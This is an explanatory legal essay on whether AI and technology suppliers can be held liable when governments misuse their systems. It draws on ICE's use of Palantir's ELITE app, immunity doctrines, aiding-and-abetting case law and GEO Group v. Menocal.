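# Holding AI suppliers liable when governments misuse their systems

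## Why people sue the supplier instead of the government

When a government harms someone with technology it has bought, the injured person sometimes sues the company that sold it. Telephone companies have faced such suits over wiretapping, network and spyware firms over surveillance by foreign states, and software firms over automated accusations of fraud. The main reason is sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a government without its consent. Legislatures have consented only in part, so many claims for money fail before a court examines the facts closely. A supplier, meaning a company that sells or licenses technology or services to a government, has no sovereign immunity of its own. ("Vendor" and "contractor" mean the same thing except where a law distinguishes them.) Public agencies buy most of their AI systems from private companies, according to *Disclosure or Marketing?*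 (2026), so there is usually a supplier to sue. It is less clear whether these suits restrain the government or only shift the cost to the supplier.

A raid in Oregon illustrates the problem. On October 30, 2025, officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US immigration police, arrested more than 30 farmworkers around the town of Woodburn. ICE agents later testified that they used an app called ELITE in their Oregon operations, according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. The software company Palantir developed the app. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) reports that ELITE can map potential deportation targets, compile dossiers on them and attach a confidence score to each person's current address, and that agents also use it to find "target rich" areas. The Department of Homeland Security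 (DHS), ICE's parent department, describes a more limited tool. It says ELITE produces cleaned-up address data, is not supposed to be a principal basis for legally significant decisions, and falls outside the "high impact" class of AI that needs closer oversight.

One of the people arrested, called M-J-M-A in court papers, was in a van on her way to work. Officers smashed the window, pulled her out and scanned her face with a second app, which returned two different names, according to IBTimes UK. Her lawyers filed a habeas petition that day, demanding that the government justify holding her, and ICE released her within days. Her case, summarised in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, became a class action. In February 2026 Judge Mustafa Kasubhai found evidence of a pattern of warrantless arrests in Oregon without the individual assessment of escape risk that the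 law requires, and ordered ICE to stop making them while the case continued. The government appealed. By November he had found that ICE violated his order and that an officer had lied in an arrest report, according to OPB's *‘This is sloppy work’* (2026). Lawyers reached only five of the Woodburn workers. All five won their release, and courts held their detentions unlawful, according to OPB's *Five farmworkers released after Woodburn ICE detentions deemed unlawful* (2025).

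Release and an injunction can stop a wrong, but they don't compensate the person harmed. If M-J-M-A wanted damages, she would need a different claim and perhaps a different defendant. Her existing suit names ICE, DHS and several officials, but not Palantir.

### The federal government

Until 1946, a person wrongfully injured by a federal employee could, in practice, get compensation only by persuading Congress to pass a private bill. Contino and Kuersten (2023) report in *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)* that the Congress of 1939–40 considered more than 1,700 of these bills and enacted over 300. The FTCA moved these claims to the courts by letting people sue the United States for money when a federal employee, acting within the scope of the job, injures them through a negligent or wrongful act for which a private person would be liable under the law of the state where it happened.

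Claims under the Act rest on state tort law, which covers civil injuries. M-J-M-A could therefore allege false arrest, but she could not use the Act to claim damages for a breach of the Constitution as such. She would first have to file an administrative claim within two years of the arrest, then give the government six months to investigate, settle, refuse or ignore it (NPR, *Immigration advocates are turning to an obscure law*, 2026). If the case reached trial, a judge would normally decide it without a jury.

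The United States does pay claims under the Act, including about $525 million in the 2022 fiscal year. Immigration raids have since led to many new claims. *We're Fighting Back Against ICE's Abuses* (Cader, 2026) describes 54 that affiliates of the American Civil Liberties Union announced on a single day in July 2026. In November Dayanne Figueroa, a US citizen whom officers had dragged from her car by the legs in Chicago, filed one of the first lawsuits after DHS failed to answer her claim within six months. She is asking for up to $1 million. According to *Trump faces looming wave of ICE lawsuits* (Gibson, 2026), her lawyers expect the government to argue that the officers were exercising discretion, and the Justice Department has already stressed that the Act is only a "limited waiver" of immunity.

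The discretionary-function exception preserves the government's immunity for choices that involve policy judgment, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused." Courts ask whether the employee had a choice and, if so, whether it was the kind that involves public policy considerations. The exception does not apply if a federal statute, regulation or policy dictates what the employee must do. In *Rich v. United States* (2015), a prisoner stabbed by gang members argued that officials should have housed him apart from them. The rules permitted separation but did not require it, so this claim failed. The government has also won on this ground in cases about radiation, asbestos and Agent Orange.

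The Act originally excluded most intentional wrongs, but Congress later added the law-enforcement proviso, which lets victims recover for six of them when federal officers are responsible (*Harvard Law Review* comment, *Federal Tort Claims Act*). In *Martin v. United States* (2025), a case about a raid on the wrong house, the Supreme Court ruled 9–0 that the proviso overrides only the exclusion for intentional wrongs (SCOTUSblog, *Martin v. United States*). Some plaintiffs had hoped it would override the discretion defence too, but that defence can still defeat a claim for false arrest.

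An officer has no discretion to skip an assessment that the law requires, so an arrest like M-J-M-A's is a fairly good candidate for a claim. Decisions about whether to use ELITE, how much weight to give its confidence scores and which neighbourhoods to target look much more like policy. If courts agree, the victim can sue over the officer's conduct but not over the agency's reliance on the software.

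The Act also limits the government's liability to the acts of its employees, and Congress excluded independent contractors from the definition of "employee". Someone injured by a contractor must therefore seek compensation from the contractor. Most courts decide whether someone is a contractor by asking whether the government could control the detailed physical performance of the work. Nurse anaesthetists at federal hospitals have usually counted as employees on this test, because surgeons direct them, while physicians have usually counted as contractors. A software company writing code in its own offices would almost certainly be a contractor. If a bug in ELITE sent officers to the wrong house, the United States might be liable for what the officers did there, but any claim for the bug would have to be against Palantir.

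### States and individual officials

State governments have their own immunity. The Eleventh Amendment and the Supreme Court doctrine built around it keep most damages suits against states out of federal court, and in *Alden v. Maine* (1999) the Court held that Congress generally cannot force states to face such suits in their own courts either. The main civil rights statute, Section 1983 (1871), lets people sue those who violate their federal rights while acting under state law, but in *Will v. Michigan Department of State Police* (1989) the Court decided that a state is not a "person" who can be liable under it. Cities and counties can be liable if their own policy or custom caused the violation. Federal courts may still order state officials to stop breaking federal law, but such an order does not compensate the victim.

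States can consent to be sued, and most have passed tort claims acts with their own caps on damages and exceptions. They sometimes pay substantial sums. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a $20 million settlement paid by Michigan's unemployment agency.

Suing the officer personally is no easier. Federal employees are immune from ordinary tort claims over acts within the scope of their jobs, even when an exception in the Federal Tort Claims Act also protects the United States. One federal appeals court acknowledged that this can leave "certain tort victims without any remedy." Since *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), people have also been able, in principle, to sue federal officers for damages over some constitutional violations. But the Supreme Court has narrowed that right for decades, and in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) it refused to apply it to a Border Patrol agent.

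Qualified immunity also protects state and federal officials unless they violated a constitutional right that was already clearly established. In practice, judges look for an earlier decision on closely similar facts, and for a new technology there often isn't one. An officer who trusted a doubtful address score, for example, could say that no court had ruled on whether doing so was constitutional.

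### The case for suing the supplier, and the objection to it

Because the government and its officials are so well protected from lawsuits, the supplier can look like the best remaining defendant. It has money or insurance, and it knows how its product fails. A suit that survives the early stages also brings discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence, which may reveal how the agency used the system. Above all, the supplier can write limits into its contract or refuse to sell, so liability that the law cannot impose on the government might still affect what the government gets. On this argument, immunity shifts practical accountability to the supplier.

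Crawford and Schultz, in *AI Systems as State Actors*, observed that scholars had studied at length how to hold governments accountable for their use of AI but had paid very little attention to the vendors. They propose that courts sometimes treat the vendor as part of the state, so that the Constitution binds it directly. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) sets out their three tests: whether the company performs a function that governments have traditionally and exclusively performed, whether the state coerced or significantly encouraged the company's actions, and whether the company and public officials are "pervasively entwined".

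The objection is that courts and legislatures may give the supplier the same protection as the government. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court barred state-law claims against a federal contractor where liability would create a "significant conflict" with federal policy. The Court reasoned in part that contractors would pass the cost of judgments on to the government through higher prices. But supplier liability would have to raise the government's costs in this way to influence it, so the Court treated as a defect the effect that the accountability argument relies on.

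Suppliers may also have other protections. The Yearsley defence, often called derivative sovereign immunity, covers a federal contractor that did only what the government validly authorised. The state secrets privilege lets the US government keep evidence out of court on national security grounds, which sometimes ends the case. Congress can pass a law granting retroactive immunity, which removes liability for acts already committed. The government can also agree to indemnify a supplier, meaning it promises to cover the supplier's legal costs or damages. The Congressional Research Service's *Tort Suits Against Federal Contractors* (2014) notes that agencies have sometimes made that promise to contractors.

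This objection applies to some products more than others. Courts have applied *Boyle* mainly to military contractors and have been reluctant to extend it further, and Contino and Kuersten explain that the government must have required the conduct that broke state law. A company that builds a weapon to a military specification can often show this, but a developer that sells a general-purpose AI model to thousands of customers would struggle to, at least for the model's basic design. The objection also complicates Crawford and Schultz's proposal, because the more a supplier looks like an arm of the state, the stronger the case for holding it to the Constitution and the more plausible its claim to the state's protections.

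### When a supplier would refuse

A simple model shows how these pieces fit together. Suppose a supplier cares only about money and is weighing a sale that might lead to unlawful detentions. It refuses the sale, or insists on restrictions that would cost it the sale, only if

p × (1 − s) × L + R > M + G

p is the chance that the supplier will have to pay damages, L is the size of the loss, and s is the share of that loss that the government covers. R is the reputational cost of selling, M is the profit, and G is the cost the government can impose on a supplier that refuses.

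In an invented example, a supplier would make a $20 million profit from a sale but face a 5% chance of a $200 million loss. The government would cover half of that loss, and it could impose $50 million of costs if the supplier refused to sell. Refusing or selling would have no reputational cost. The supplier's expected loss from selling is 0.05 × 0.5 × $200 million, or $5 million, while refusing would cost it $70 million in lost profit and imposed costs, so it would readily sell. If the government covered nothing, the expected loss would rise only to $10 million, and the chance of having to pay would need to exceed 35% before refusal made sense.

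| Share of the loss the government covers | Chance of paying needed, if refusal costs $50m | Chance of paying needed, if refusal costs nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 10% |
| Half | 70% | 20% |
| All | No chance is high enough | No chance is high enough |

These numbers are invented and are not evidence about real firms, but they illustrate which changes would matter most. If the government covers half the supplier's liability, the supplier would refuse once its chance of paying exceeds 70%. Ending the indemnity lowers that threshold to 35%, while ending the government's power to punish a refusal instead lowers it to 20%. Reputation alone could also lead the supplier to refuse. With half the liability covered and a 5% chance of paying, this would take a reputational cost above $65 million, which is easier to imagine for a company with millions of consumers and restless staff than for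 one that depends on government contracts.

The model omits legal fees, which a supplier must pay even if it wins. It also leaves out that a small firm can lose no more than its assets, which lowers L, and that the supplier profits now while a judgment may take a decade. Some executives will also refuse to sell on principle, regardless of the calculated result.

Foreign governments have immunity in US courts, which one spyware maker tried to claim for itself because its customers were governments. Plaintiffs who sue a supplier still need a cause of action, which is a legal right to bring that kind of claim. Without one, a court must dismiss the case, however grave the facts. For abuses abroad, plaintiffs in US courts have relied on the Alien Tort Statute (ATS), a 1789 law that lets federal courts hear non-citizens' claims for wrongs that violate international law. They have also used the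 Torture Victim Protection Act (TVPA), which lets victims sue individuals who torture or kill under a foreign state's authority. The supplier has rarely done the harm itself, so the plaintiff usually has to prove aiding and abetting, meaning that the company knowingly gave substantial help to someone else's wrong and is therefore liable too. Complicity, a term from criminal and international law, is the wider idea of responsibility for helping with a wrong.

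G is real too. When Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would not drop two limits on military use, the US government designated it a "supply chain risk". *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) says the government also threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, a law for commandeering private production in emergencies. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted contract rules on the same principle, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI and the dangerous fiction of all lawful use*. An "any lawful use" clause lets the government use a system for anything legal, whatever the supplier's policy says. A supplier that signs one gives up most of its power to restrict use and can then only choose whether to sell.

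### When a refusal would matter

A supplier's refusal restrains the government only if the government cannot easily buy or build a replacement. Some agencies cannot, at least for a while. When ICE bought ImmigrationOS, another Palantir system, it skipped competitive bidding and cited urgency and Palantir's unique capacity to deliver. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues point out that this reasoning can turn an agency's past purchases into a reason never to consider other suppliers. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns that vendors may design products to make switching expensive, and suggests that government develop its own systems for core functions. The same dependence would make a supplier's refusal effective.

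*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) treats a supplier's power to withdraw as a risk to the state, and proposes an architecture that lets the military swap one model for another. If rivals are ready to step in, a supplier's refusal achieves little and the government has little reason to punish it. If nobody else can do the job, refusal would hurt the government, which then has every reason to make the punishment as severe as it can.

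A suit against a supplier can succeed in one way and fail in another. Contino and Kuersten give tort law at least two functions, compensating the injured and deterring the wrongdoer. When a government uses a supplier's system, deterrence can mean changing the supplier's conduct or the government's. Palantir might, hypothetically, pay M-J-M-A a settlement and change nothing. It might rewrite its contract or withdraw ELITE, and ICE might move to a competitor's product within the year. Or ICE's officers might begin assessing each person before an arrest, which is what the Oregon plaintiffs asked for. Compensation, a change in the supplier's conduct and a change in the government's conduct each need their own evidence, and a large payment does not show that either the supplier or the government changed its conduct.

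## Twitter v. Taamneh: when supplying a wrongdoer makes a company an accomplice

On January 1, 2017, a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a US anti-terrorism law, according to the law firm Akerman. The family argued that the companies knew ISIS used their platforms to recruit members, raise money and spread propaganda, and did too little to stop it. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The user in that case was a terrorist group rather than a government, but someone suing Palantir over an unlawful arrest by ICE officers would face the same question of when supplying a wrongdoer makes a company liable for the wrong.

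The Anti-Terrorism Act lets US nationals sue over injuries from international terrorism. In 2016 Congress extended liability to anyone who "aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance" to a terrorist act, if an officially designated terrorist organisation committed, planned or authorised the act. Congress did not define aiding and abetting but told courts to follow *Halberstam v. Welch*, a case about a burglar and his bookkeeper that the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided in 1983.

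### Halberstam v. Welch

Bernard Welch stole antiques and jewellery, and on December 5, 1980 he killed Michael Halberstam during a break-in. His partner, Linda Hamilton, never joined his burglaries, and he did not tell her where the goods came from. According to Whittemore's case brief, *Halberstam v. Welch*, she kept track of the stock in their basement, did his secretarial work and accepted cheques that his buyers made out to her. By 1978 the couple's income exceeded $1 million a year. Halberstam's widow sued, and Judge Wald, writing for the appeals court, upheld a judgment holding Hamilton civilly liable for the killing. Hamilton did not know that Welch would kill anyone, but she knew in general terms that she was helping with some kind of property crime at night, and violence is a foreseeable risk of such crime.

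The same court returned to *Halberstam* in a case about drug companies in Iraq. Judge Pillard (2026), in *Atchley v. AstraZeneca UK Limited*, restated its three elements:

1. The person whom the defendant helps commits a wrongful act that causes an injury.
2. The defendant is generally aware, while helping, of having a role in an illegal or tortious activity.
3. The defendant knowingly and substantially assists the main wrong.

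To decide whether help is substantial, courts look at six factors: the nature of the wrongful act, the amount of help, whether the defendant was present, the defendant's relationship with the wrongdoer, the defendant's state of mind, and how long the help lasted. Hamilton was not present at the killing, but she had a close relationship with Welch and had helped him for years with an essential part of theft, turning stolen goods into money that looks legitimate.

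### Why the platforms won

In *Taamneh* the Supreme Court held that the idea underlying these elements and factors is "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing," and it warned against treating them as a checklist. Courts weigh knowledge and substantial help together, so a plaintiff with weak evidence of one needs strong evidence of the other. The companies must also have assisted the attack that injured the plaintiffs, and general support for ISIS would not normally be enough.

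The family's case was weak on every point. ISIS supporters opened accounts on the same terms as everyone else. The companies' recommendation algorithms showed ISIS content to users who seemed likely to be interested in it, but they treated all other content the same way. The Court described the companies' relationship with ISIS supporters as "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent." The family was essentially complaining that the companies had failed to remove ISIS accounts, and the common law rarely treats inaction as aiding and abetting unless the defendant had a separate duty to act.

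The platforms' link to the nightclub attack was even weaker. The family did not allege that ISIS planned the attack on the platforms, or even that the gunman had ever used them. If the companies were liable for this attack, they would have been liable for every ISIS attack in the world. The family also alleged that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS, which is closer to ordinary financing, but gave no details about how much Google paid or how often.

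The Court left some room for other plaintiffs. A judge can infer culpability more easily when the help connects directly to the wrong. If the connection is remote, the plaintiff needs evidence of intentional help that substantially furthered the wrong. A company that provides a routine service "in an unusual way" might also be liable. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet*, suggested that courts could apply the Court's reasoning to any statute that mentions aiding and abetting without defining it.

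### Selling to customers known to be bad

Two years later, the Court considered a suit in which Mexico argued that seven American gun manufacturers supplied dealers they knew were selling illegally to traffickers for Mexican drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun makers from most suits over the criminal misuse of their products, but not if the maker knowingly violated a gun-sales law, which can include aiding and abetting someone else's violation. In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, Justice Kagan (2025) wrote for a unanimous Court that Mexico's allegations did not meet that standard.

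The Court had little doubt that illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico did not identify any specific sale that a manufacturer had assisted, or name the dealers. The manufacturers sold to independent wholesalers, who sold to the dealers, so it was unclear how a manufacturer would know what any one dealer was doing. Even if it did know, Kagan wrote, it was "far from clear" that selling to a known rogue dealer on the same terms as everyone else could ever count as aiding and abetting. Mexico also argued that pistols with names such as "El Jefe" were designed to attract cartels, but the Court answered that they might also appeal to law-abiding buyers.

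Kagan contrasted this with *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), in which a mail-order pharmacy sold morphine to a small-town doctor. An average physician needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. The pharmacy sold this doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It gave him special discounts and pressed him to buy more, although the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a supplier.

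A company that sells directly to a government agency cannot rely on the distance from the wrongdoer that protected the gun makers. It has one identifiable customer, often a negotiated contract, and sometimes staff who work alongside the officials. It can still rely on Kagan's other point, that the plaintiff must show more than a sale on ordinary terms.

### Which law allows the claim

Alassaf's family could at least bring an aiding-and-abetting claim, because Congress had written one into the statute, which it usually does not do. In *Central Bank of Denver, N. A. v. First Interstate Bank of Denver* (1994), investors who lost money when a public building authority defaulted on its bonds sued a bank for aiding a securities fraud. The Supreme Court held that the securities law they relied on covered only those who committed the fraud, not those who helped. Congress had never passed a general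 statute on civil aiding and abetting, and had instead decided the matter statute by statute. The Securities and Exchange Commission argued that liability would deter helpers and compensate victims, but the Court held that such policy arguments could not override the text.

This rule applies even to torture. In June 2026 the Court held in a suit against Cisco that neither the Alien Tort Statute nor the Torture Victim Protection Act allows private aiding-and-abetting claims (White & Case, *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability*).

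State law offers another route that does not depend on Congress. Section 876(b) of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of American common law, makes a person liable for harm from someone else's tort if they know the other person's conduct is a breach of duty and give substantial assistance or encouragement. The plaintiff still needs an underlying tort and a state whose courts accept the rule. Oregon's Supreme Court accepted it in *Granewich v. Harding* (1999), so M-J-M-A could in principle allege that a supplier aided a false arrest. She would have to show that the supplier knew officers were arresting people without the individual assessments the law requires. The contractor defences, including *Boyle*, could still defeat her claim.

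### Knowing of the wrong or wanting it

Suppose a supplier knows that an agency is using its software for unlawful arrests and disapproves, but keeps selling because the contract is profitable. Whether the supplier is an accomplice may depend on whether the law requires knowledge of the wrong or a purpose of bringing it about.

Judge Learned Hand gave the classic test for criminal law in 1938, writing that a seller is guilty of aiding a crime only if he takes part in it "as in something that he wishes to bring about." Kagan applied this standard to the gun makers because Mexico's claim relied on the federal criminal statute on aiding and abetting. Some lawyers see a similar requirement in *Taamneh*, including the law firm Paul, Weiss (2023), which summarised the decision as requiring an affirmative act intended to facilitate the offence.

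Pillard disagreed in *Atchley*. She pointed out that the Anti-Terrorism Act uses the word "knowingly" and that courts have long required less for civil liability than for criminal guilt. Hand himself wrote that a seller might be civilly liable for a crime that was merely "a natural consequence" of the sale. On her reading, the platforms' lack of any wish to help ISIS defeated the claim in *Taamneh* only because the family had shown neither a real link to the attack nor anything unusual about the companies' conduct. She still required the defendant to know more than that its help is going to a terrorist organisation. It must at least know that the help will be used for further terrorist acts or will make them materially more likely.

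*Atchley* is especially useful here because the customer was a government ministry. American victims of the militia Jaysh al-Mahdi and their families sued drug and medical equipment companies that had sold to Iraq's Ministry of Health while the militia controlled it. They allege that the companies paid bribes, typically 20% of the contract price, and delivered free drugs that the militia sold to fund its attacks. The companies objected that the plaintiffs had not traced a particular bribe to a particular attack. Pillard replied that money is fungible and that the plaintiffs had tied the companies' help to a limited set of attacks in one place and period. In January 2026 the court allowed the claim to proceed, although the plaintiffs still have to prove it.

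Pillard's reading seems stronger for state tort claims, since Section 876(b) also refers to what the defendant knows. Justice Jackson's concurrence, excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), likewise left open whether the gun makers' practices could amount to aiding and abetting under other statutes or the common law. A cautious judge might still require something close to purpose when the link between the product and the injury is weak. French criminal law, by contrast, treats knowledge as enough for complicity.

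### Three hypothetical AI suppliers

In a hypothetical case, a police agency that detains people without legal grounds buys AI from three companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar. The state's law allows an aiding-and-abetting claim, and no contractor defence applies.

Alder sells a general-purpose model through an ordinary account. The agency signs up on standard terms, and its officers use the model to summarise files and choose whom to detain. Alder knows that some of its police customers probably break the law, but it doesn't know whether this agency does. A court would very likely dismiss a claim that Alder aided the agency's wrongdoing, for the reasons the Supreme Court rejected the claim against Twitter. Even a specific complaint about the agency might not change that if Alder did nothing except leave the account open. The claim would be stronger if, after the complaint, Alder waived its usage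 policy for the agency, offered it a discount to expand the programme, or helped its officers write better instructions for choosing people to detain.

Birch builds a system for the agency and keeps improving it. After journalists publish credible reports that officers are using the system to detain people unlawfully, Birch renews the contract and continues to adjust how the system ranks targets. This resembles *Atchley* in that Birch has a tailored relationship with the agency, has helped it for a long time, and has had public warnings. But the drug companies also allegedly paid illegal bribes, and Pillard called the unusual kind of help perhaps the strongest evidence against them. Birch has a lawful contract and sends ordinary invoices, and its lawyers would say that customising software is a normal part of its business.

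Birch's liability is therefore uncertain. The plaintiff would want to show that the reports concerned this system, that Birch's staff read them before the renewal, and that later changes made unlawful detentions easier. If the engineers instead added a step requiring officers to record their legal grounds, Birch's continued support would look like an attempt to stop the abuse. A supplier would also struggle to argue that it thought the practice was legal once a judge had found a pattern of unlawful arrests, as Judge Kasubhai did in Oregon.

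Cedar designs a tool to do something unlawful. The agency asks for software that finds members of a religious minority so that officers can detain them for their beliefs, and Cedar writes it to that specification. The dispute over knowledge and purpose hardly matters here, because the specification is evidence of both, and the link to the detentions is direct. Cedar would have a stronger defense if the tool were a general search product with many lawful users, as the gun makers' pistols were, or if officers had found this plaintiff without it. Cedar could also escape liability entirely, despite the worst conduct of the three, if the only available claim arose under a federal statute that does not mention aiding and abetting.

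### Logs, monitoring and engineers on site

Plaintiffs seldom have a memo in which an executive admits knowing about abuse, so they use other evidence to show knowledge. In *Atchley* they pointed to three kinds. The companies' local agents had to sign contracts inside the ministry, where they walked past armed fighters and militia posters. News organisations and the US State Department had reported on the militia's control of the ministry. Each company also had a corporate security group that followed such reports, including one from a subscription service that described money going from the ministry to militias.

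An AI supplier may hold better evidence than any of these. Usage logs can show which officer entered a name, what the model returned and when. That could supply the link to a particular injury that was missing in *Taamneh*. The logs are weaker evidence of knowledge if no employee read them, because civil aiding and abetting generally requires actual knowledge. Abuse monitoring can provide better evidence of knowledge, since a reviewed alert can show which employee read it and when. Engineers who work inside the agency resemble the drug companies' agents in Baghdad, except that they may see the misuse itself. A supplier whose model runs on an agency's closed network may have no logs, so its engineers could be the main source of proof.

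A court has already applied some of this reasoning to an AI company. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her teenage son, who had used the Character.AI chatbot. She also sued Google, which had supplied the chatbot's developer with cloud computing and specialised chips. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed the aiding-and-abetting claim against Google to proceed. The judge reasoned that Google's services, unlike Twitter's accounts, went only to sophisticated customers, and that Google had tailored them to this one. The judge inferred Google's knowledge partly from its own staff's research into the dangers of an earlier model, which the mother said was the basis for the chatbot.

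Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* criticised that inference. At such an early stage, the judge could not consider what Google or Character Technologies had done to fix the problem after the research, which might have shown that Google thought the problem was solved. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court examined that evidence. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* concluded from the case that cloud providers, chip makers and developers of foundation models might now face similar claims.

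*Atchley* and *Garcia* suggest an objection to this kind of liability. In both cases the plaintiffs drew on the work of people whose job was to find risks, so a supplier's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to look for them. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that courts in product liability cases already admit internal safety reports to prove what a company knew or could foresee. It also proposes using an AI system's own predictions to measure what its developer should have known. That standard would make ignorance less of an advantage in a negligence case, but it would not prove the actual knowledge that an accomplice claim needs.

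The objection is much weaker for a company like Alder. Under *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson*, a company that sees misuse and merely fails to stop it is usually not an accomplice, so monitoring an ordinary service adds little risk. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in a recent copyright case. Music companies used more than 163,000 infringement notices to argue that the internet provider Cox knowingly kept serving pirates, and a jury awarded them $1 billion, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). In March 2026 the Court ruled for Cox, holding that knowing about infringement is not enough to establish the necessary intent, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. The think tank AEI reads the decision as protecting providers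 even when a continuing relationship with customers would let them monitor misuse. However, copyright has its own rules on secondary liability, and a state court hearing a false-arrest claim need not follow them.

Birch faces a real risk, because the claim against it grows stronger each time its staff review an alert and then improve the system again. Choosing not to look at the alerts would be poor protection. A Just Security guide to criminal liability for generative AI notes that prosecutors can sometimes prove a mental state by showing that the defendant avoided learning the facts, and civil plaintiffs could try a similar argument. Birch would do better to monitor how the agency uses the system, act on what it finds by restricting access or refusing the next upgrade, and keep a record of what it did.

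## GEO Group v. Menocal: can a contractor share the government's immunity?

In 2014 ICE held Alejandro Menocal at a detention centre in Aurora, Colorado, which the private prison company GEO Group runs for the agency. GEO made detainees clean the common areas without pay, and anyone who refused risked escalating punishments, up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. It paid $1 a day for other work, including cooking, laundry and, according to Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case* (2026), running the library. Menocal sued GEO that year on behalf of the facility's detainees, claiming that the cleaning rule broke a federal ban on forced labour and that the $1 programme unjustly enriched GEO under Colorado law by saving it the cost of hiring staff.

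Because GEO is an independent contractor, the detainees could not use the Federal Tort Claims Act to sue the United States over GEO's work rules. GEO argued that it had the Yearsley defence because ICE had "authorized and directed" the rules through the contract. In 2022 the trial judge found that the contract did not require GEO to adopt either policy. GEO had devised them itself and "far exceeded its contractual obligations," so the case had to go to trial. GEO appealed immediately. In *GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (2026), the Supreme Court had to decide whether GEO could appeal before trial. That depended on whether a contractor shares the government's immunity or only has a defence of its own.

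### Valid authority, and staying within it

The defence is named after *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), in which a family sued a company that the government had hired to redirect the Missouri River. The company built dikes where its contract required, and the river washed away about 95 acres of the family's farm. The family accepted that the government had ordered all of the work, and the Supreme Court held that the company was not liable. Someone who acts for the government can be liable on two grounds, either that the government had no valid power to authorise the act or that the agent went beyond the authority it received, and neither applied to the dikes.

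The Yearsleys could still have recovered their loss from the government. When the United States takes private land for navigation works, it implicitly promises to pay, and the owner can claim the money in a special court. Someone wrongfully arrested has no equally dependable claim against the government, so the same defence could leave that person with nobody to sue.

In *Campbell-Ewald v. Gomez* (2016), a contractor that had exceeded its authority tried to share the government's immunity. According to Justia's summary of the case, the Navy hired the advertising agency Campbell-Ewald to send recruiting texts only to people who had opted in. Gomez received one without having agreed to it. He could sue only the agency, because Congress had not authorised suits against the federal government under the telemarketing law he relied on. The agency had worked closely with the Navy, which had approved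 parts of the campaign, and it claimed a share of the Navy's immunity. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the agency had broken both federal law and the Navy's instructions.

### Why GEO had to wait

Federal appeals courts normally hear a case only after the trial court has finished with it, but they make an exception for a few kinds of order that a later appeal could not put right. Immunity from suit is a right to avoid the trial itself, so an appeal after trial comes too late to protect it. A defence to liability does not need an early appeal, because an appeals court can still reverse the judgment after trial.

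All nine justices agreed that *Yearsley* gives contractors a defence to liability, not an immunity. Kagan, who wrote the *Menocal* opinion, reasoned that an immunity protects a defendant whether or not it broke the law, while *Yearsley* protects a contractor only if it acted lawfully. She added that the government's sovereign immunity does not extend to those who work for it. The US government filed a brief supporting the detainees on this point, even though GEO was its contractor.

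The ruling sent the case back for the trial that GEO had tried to avoid. If GEO loses, it can raise *Yearsley* again on appeal. A trial judge can also certify an especially difficult and important question for early appeal, but the Colorado judge saw no reason to. Illinois Lawyer Now's *When Can a Defendant Immediately Appeal a Denied Defense in Federal Court* (2026) argues that the decision matters mostly for timing and litigation leverage. When the Court ruled, the lawsuit was more than eleven years old, and GEO's attempt to appeal early had taken more than three of those years. A supplier that loses a *Yearsley* argument now has to weigh the cost of a trial when deciding whether to settle.

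Justices Thomas and Alito wrote separately. Thomas agreed that *Yearsley* is a defence but declined to apply the exception for early appeals, because he thinks Congress rather than judges should decide which orders people can appeal early. Alito thought the majority relied too heavily on whether a protection depends on the defendant having obeyed the law. He pointed out that qualified immunity often depends on that too, yet defendants can appeal early when a judge denies it. He would instead ask whether making the defendant wait would endanger an important public interest. He thought it would not here, partly because contractors can often claim qualified immunity, which protects more conduct than *Yearsley* does.

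Alito's reason may matter more to AI suppliers than the main holding. The Court has denied qualified immunity to private prison guards in civil rights suits, but it has not decided whether a corporation can claim it. If corporations can, a supplier sued over a new technology could argue that no earlier case had clearly established the right at issue, and could appeal immediately if the judge rejected that argument. Much of what the detainees won in *Menocal* would then be of little use against that supplier.

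### Boyle and designs the government approved

A company that makes a product, rather than providing a service as GEO did, can also use the defence in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, survived a crash off the Virginia coast in 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut once the helicopter was submerged. *Boyle as Constitutional Preemption* (2025) recounts that the estate could not sue the United States or the officials who approved the design, so it sued the manufacturer. A jury awarded $725,000.

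Justice Scalia, writing for a 5–4 majority, held that state law cannot make a supplier liable for a design defect in military equipment if:

1. federal officials approved "reasonably precise specifications" for the equipment,
2. the finished product matched those specifications, and
3. the supplier told the government about any dangers that only the supplier knew of.

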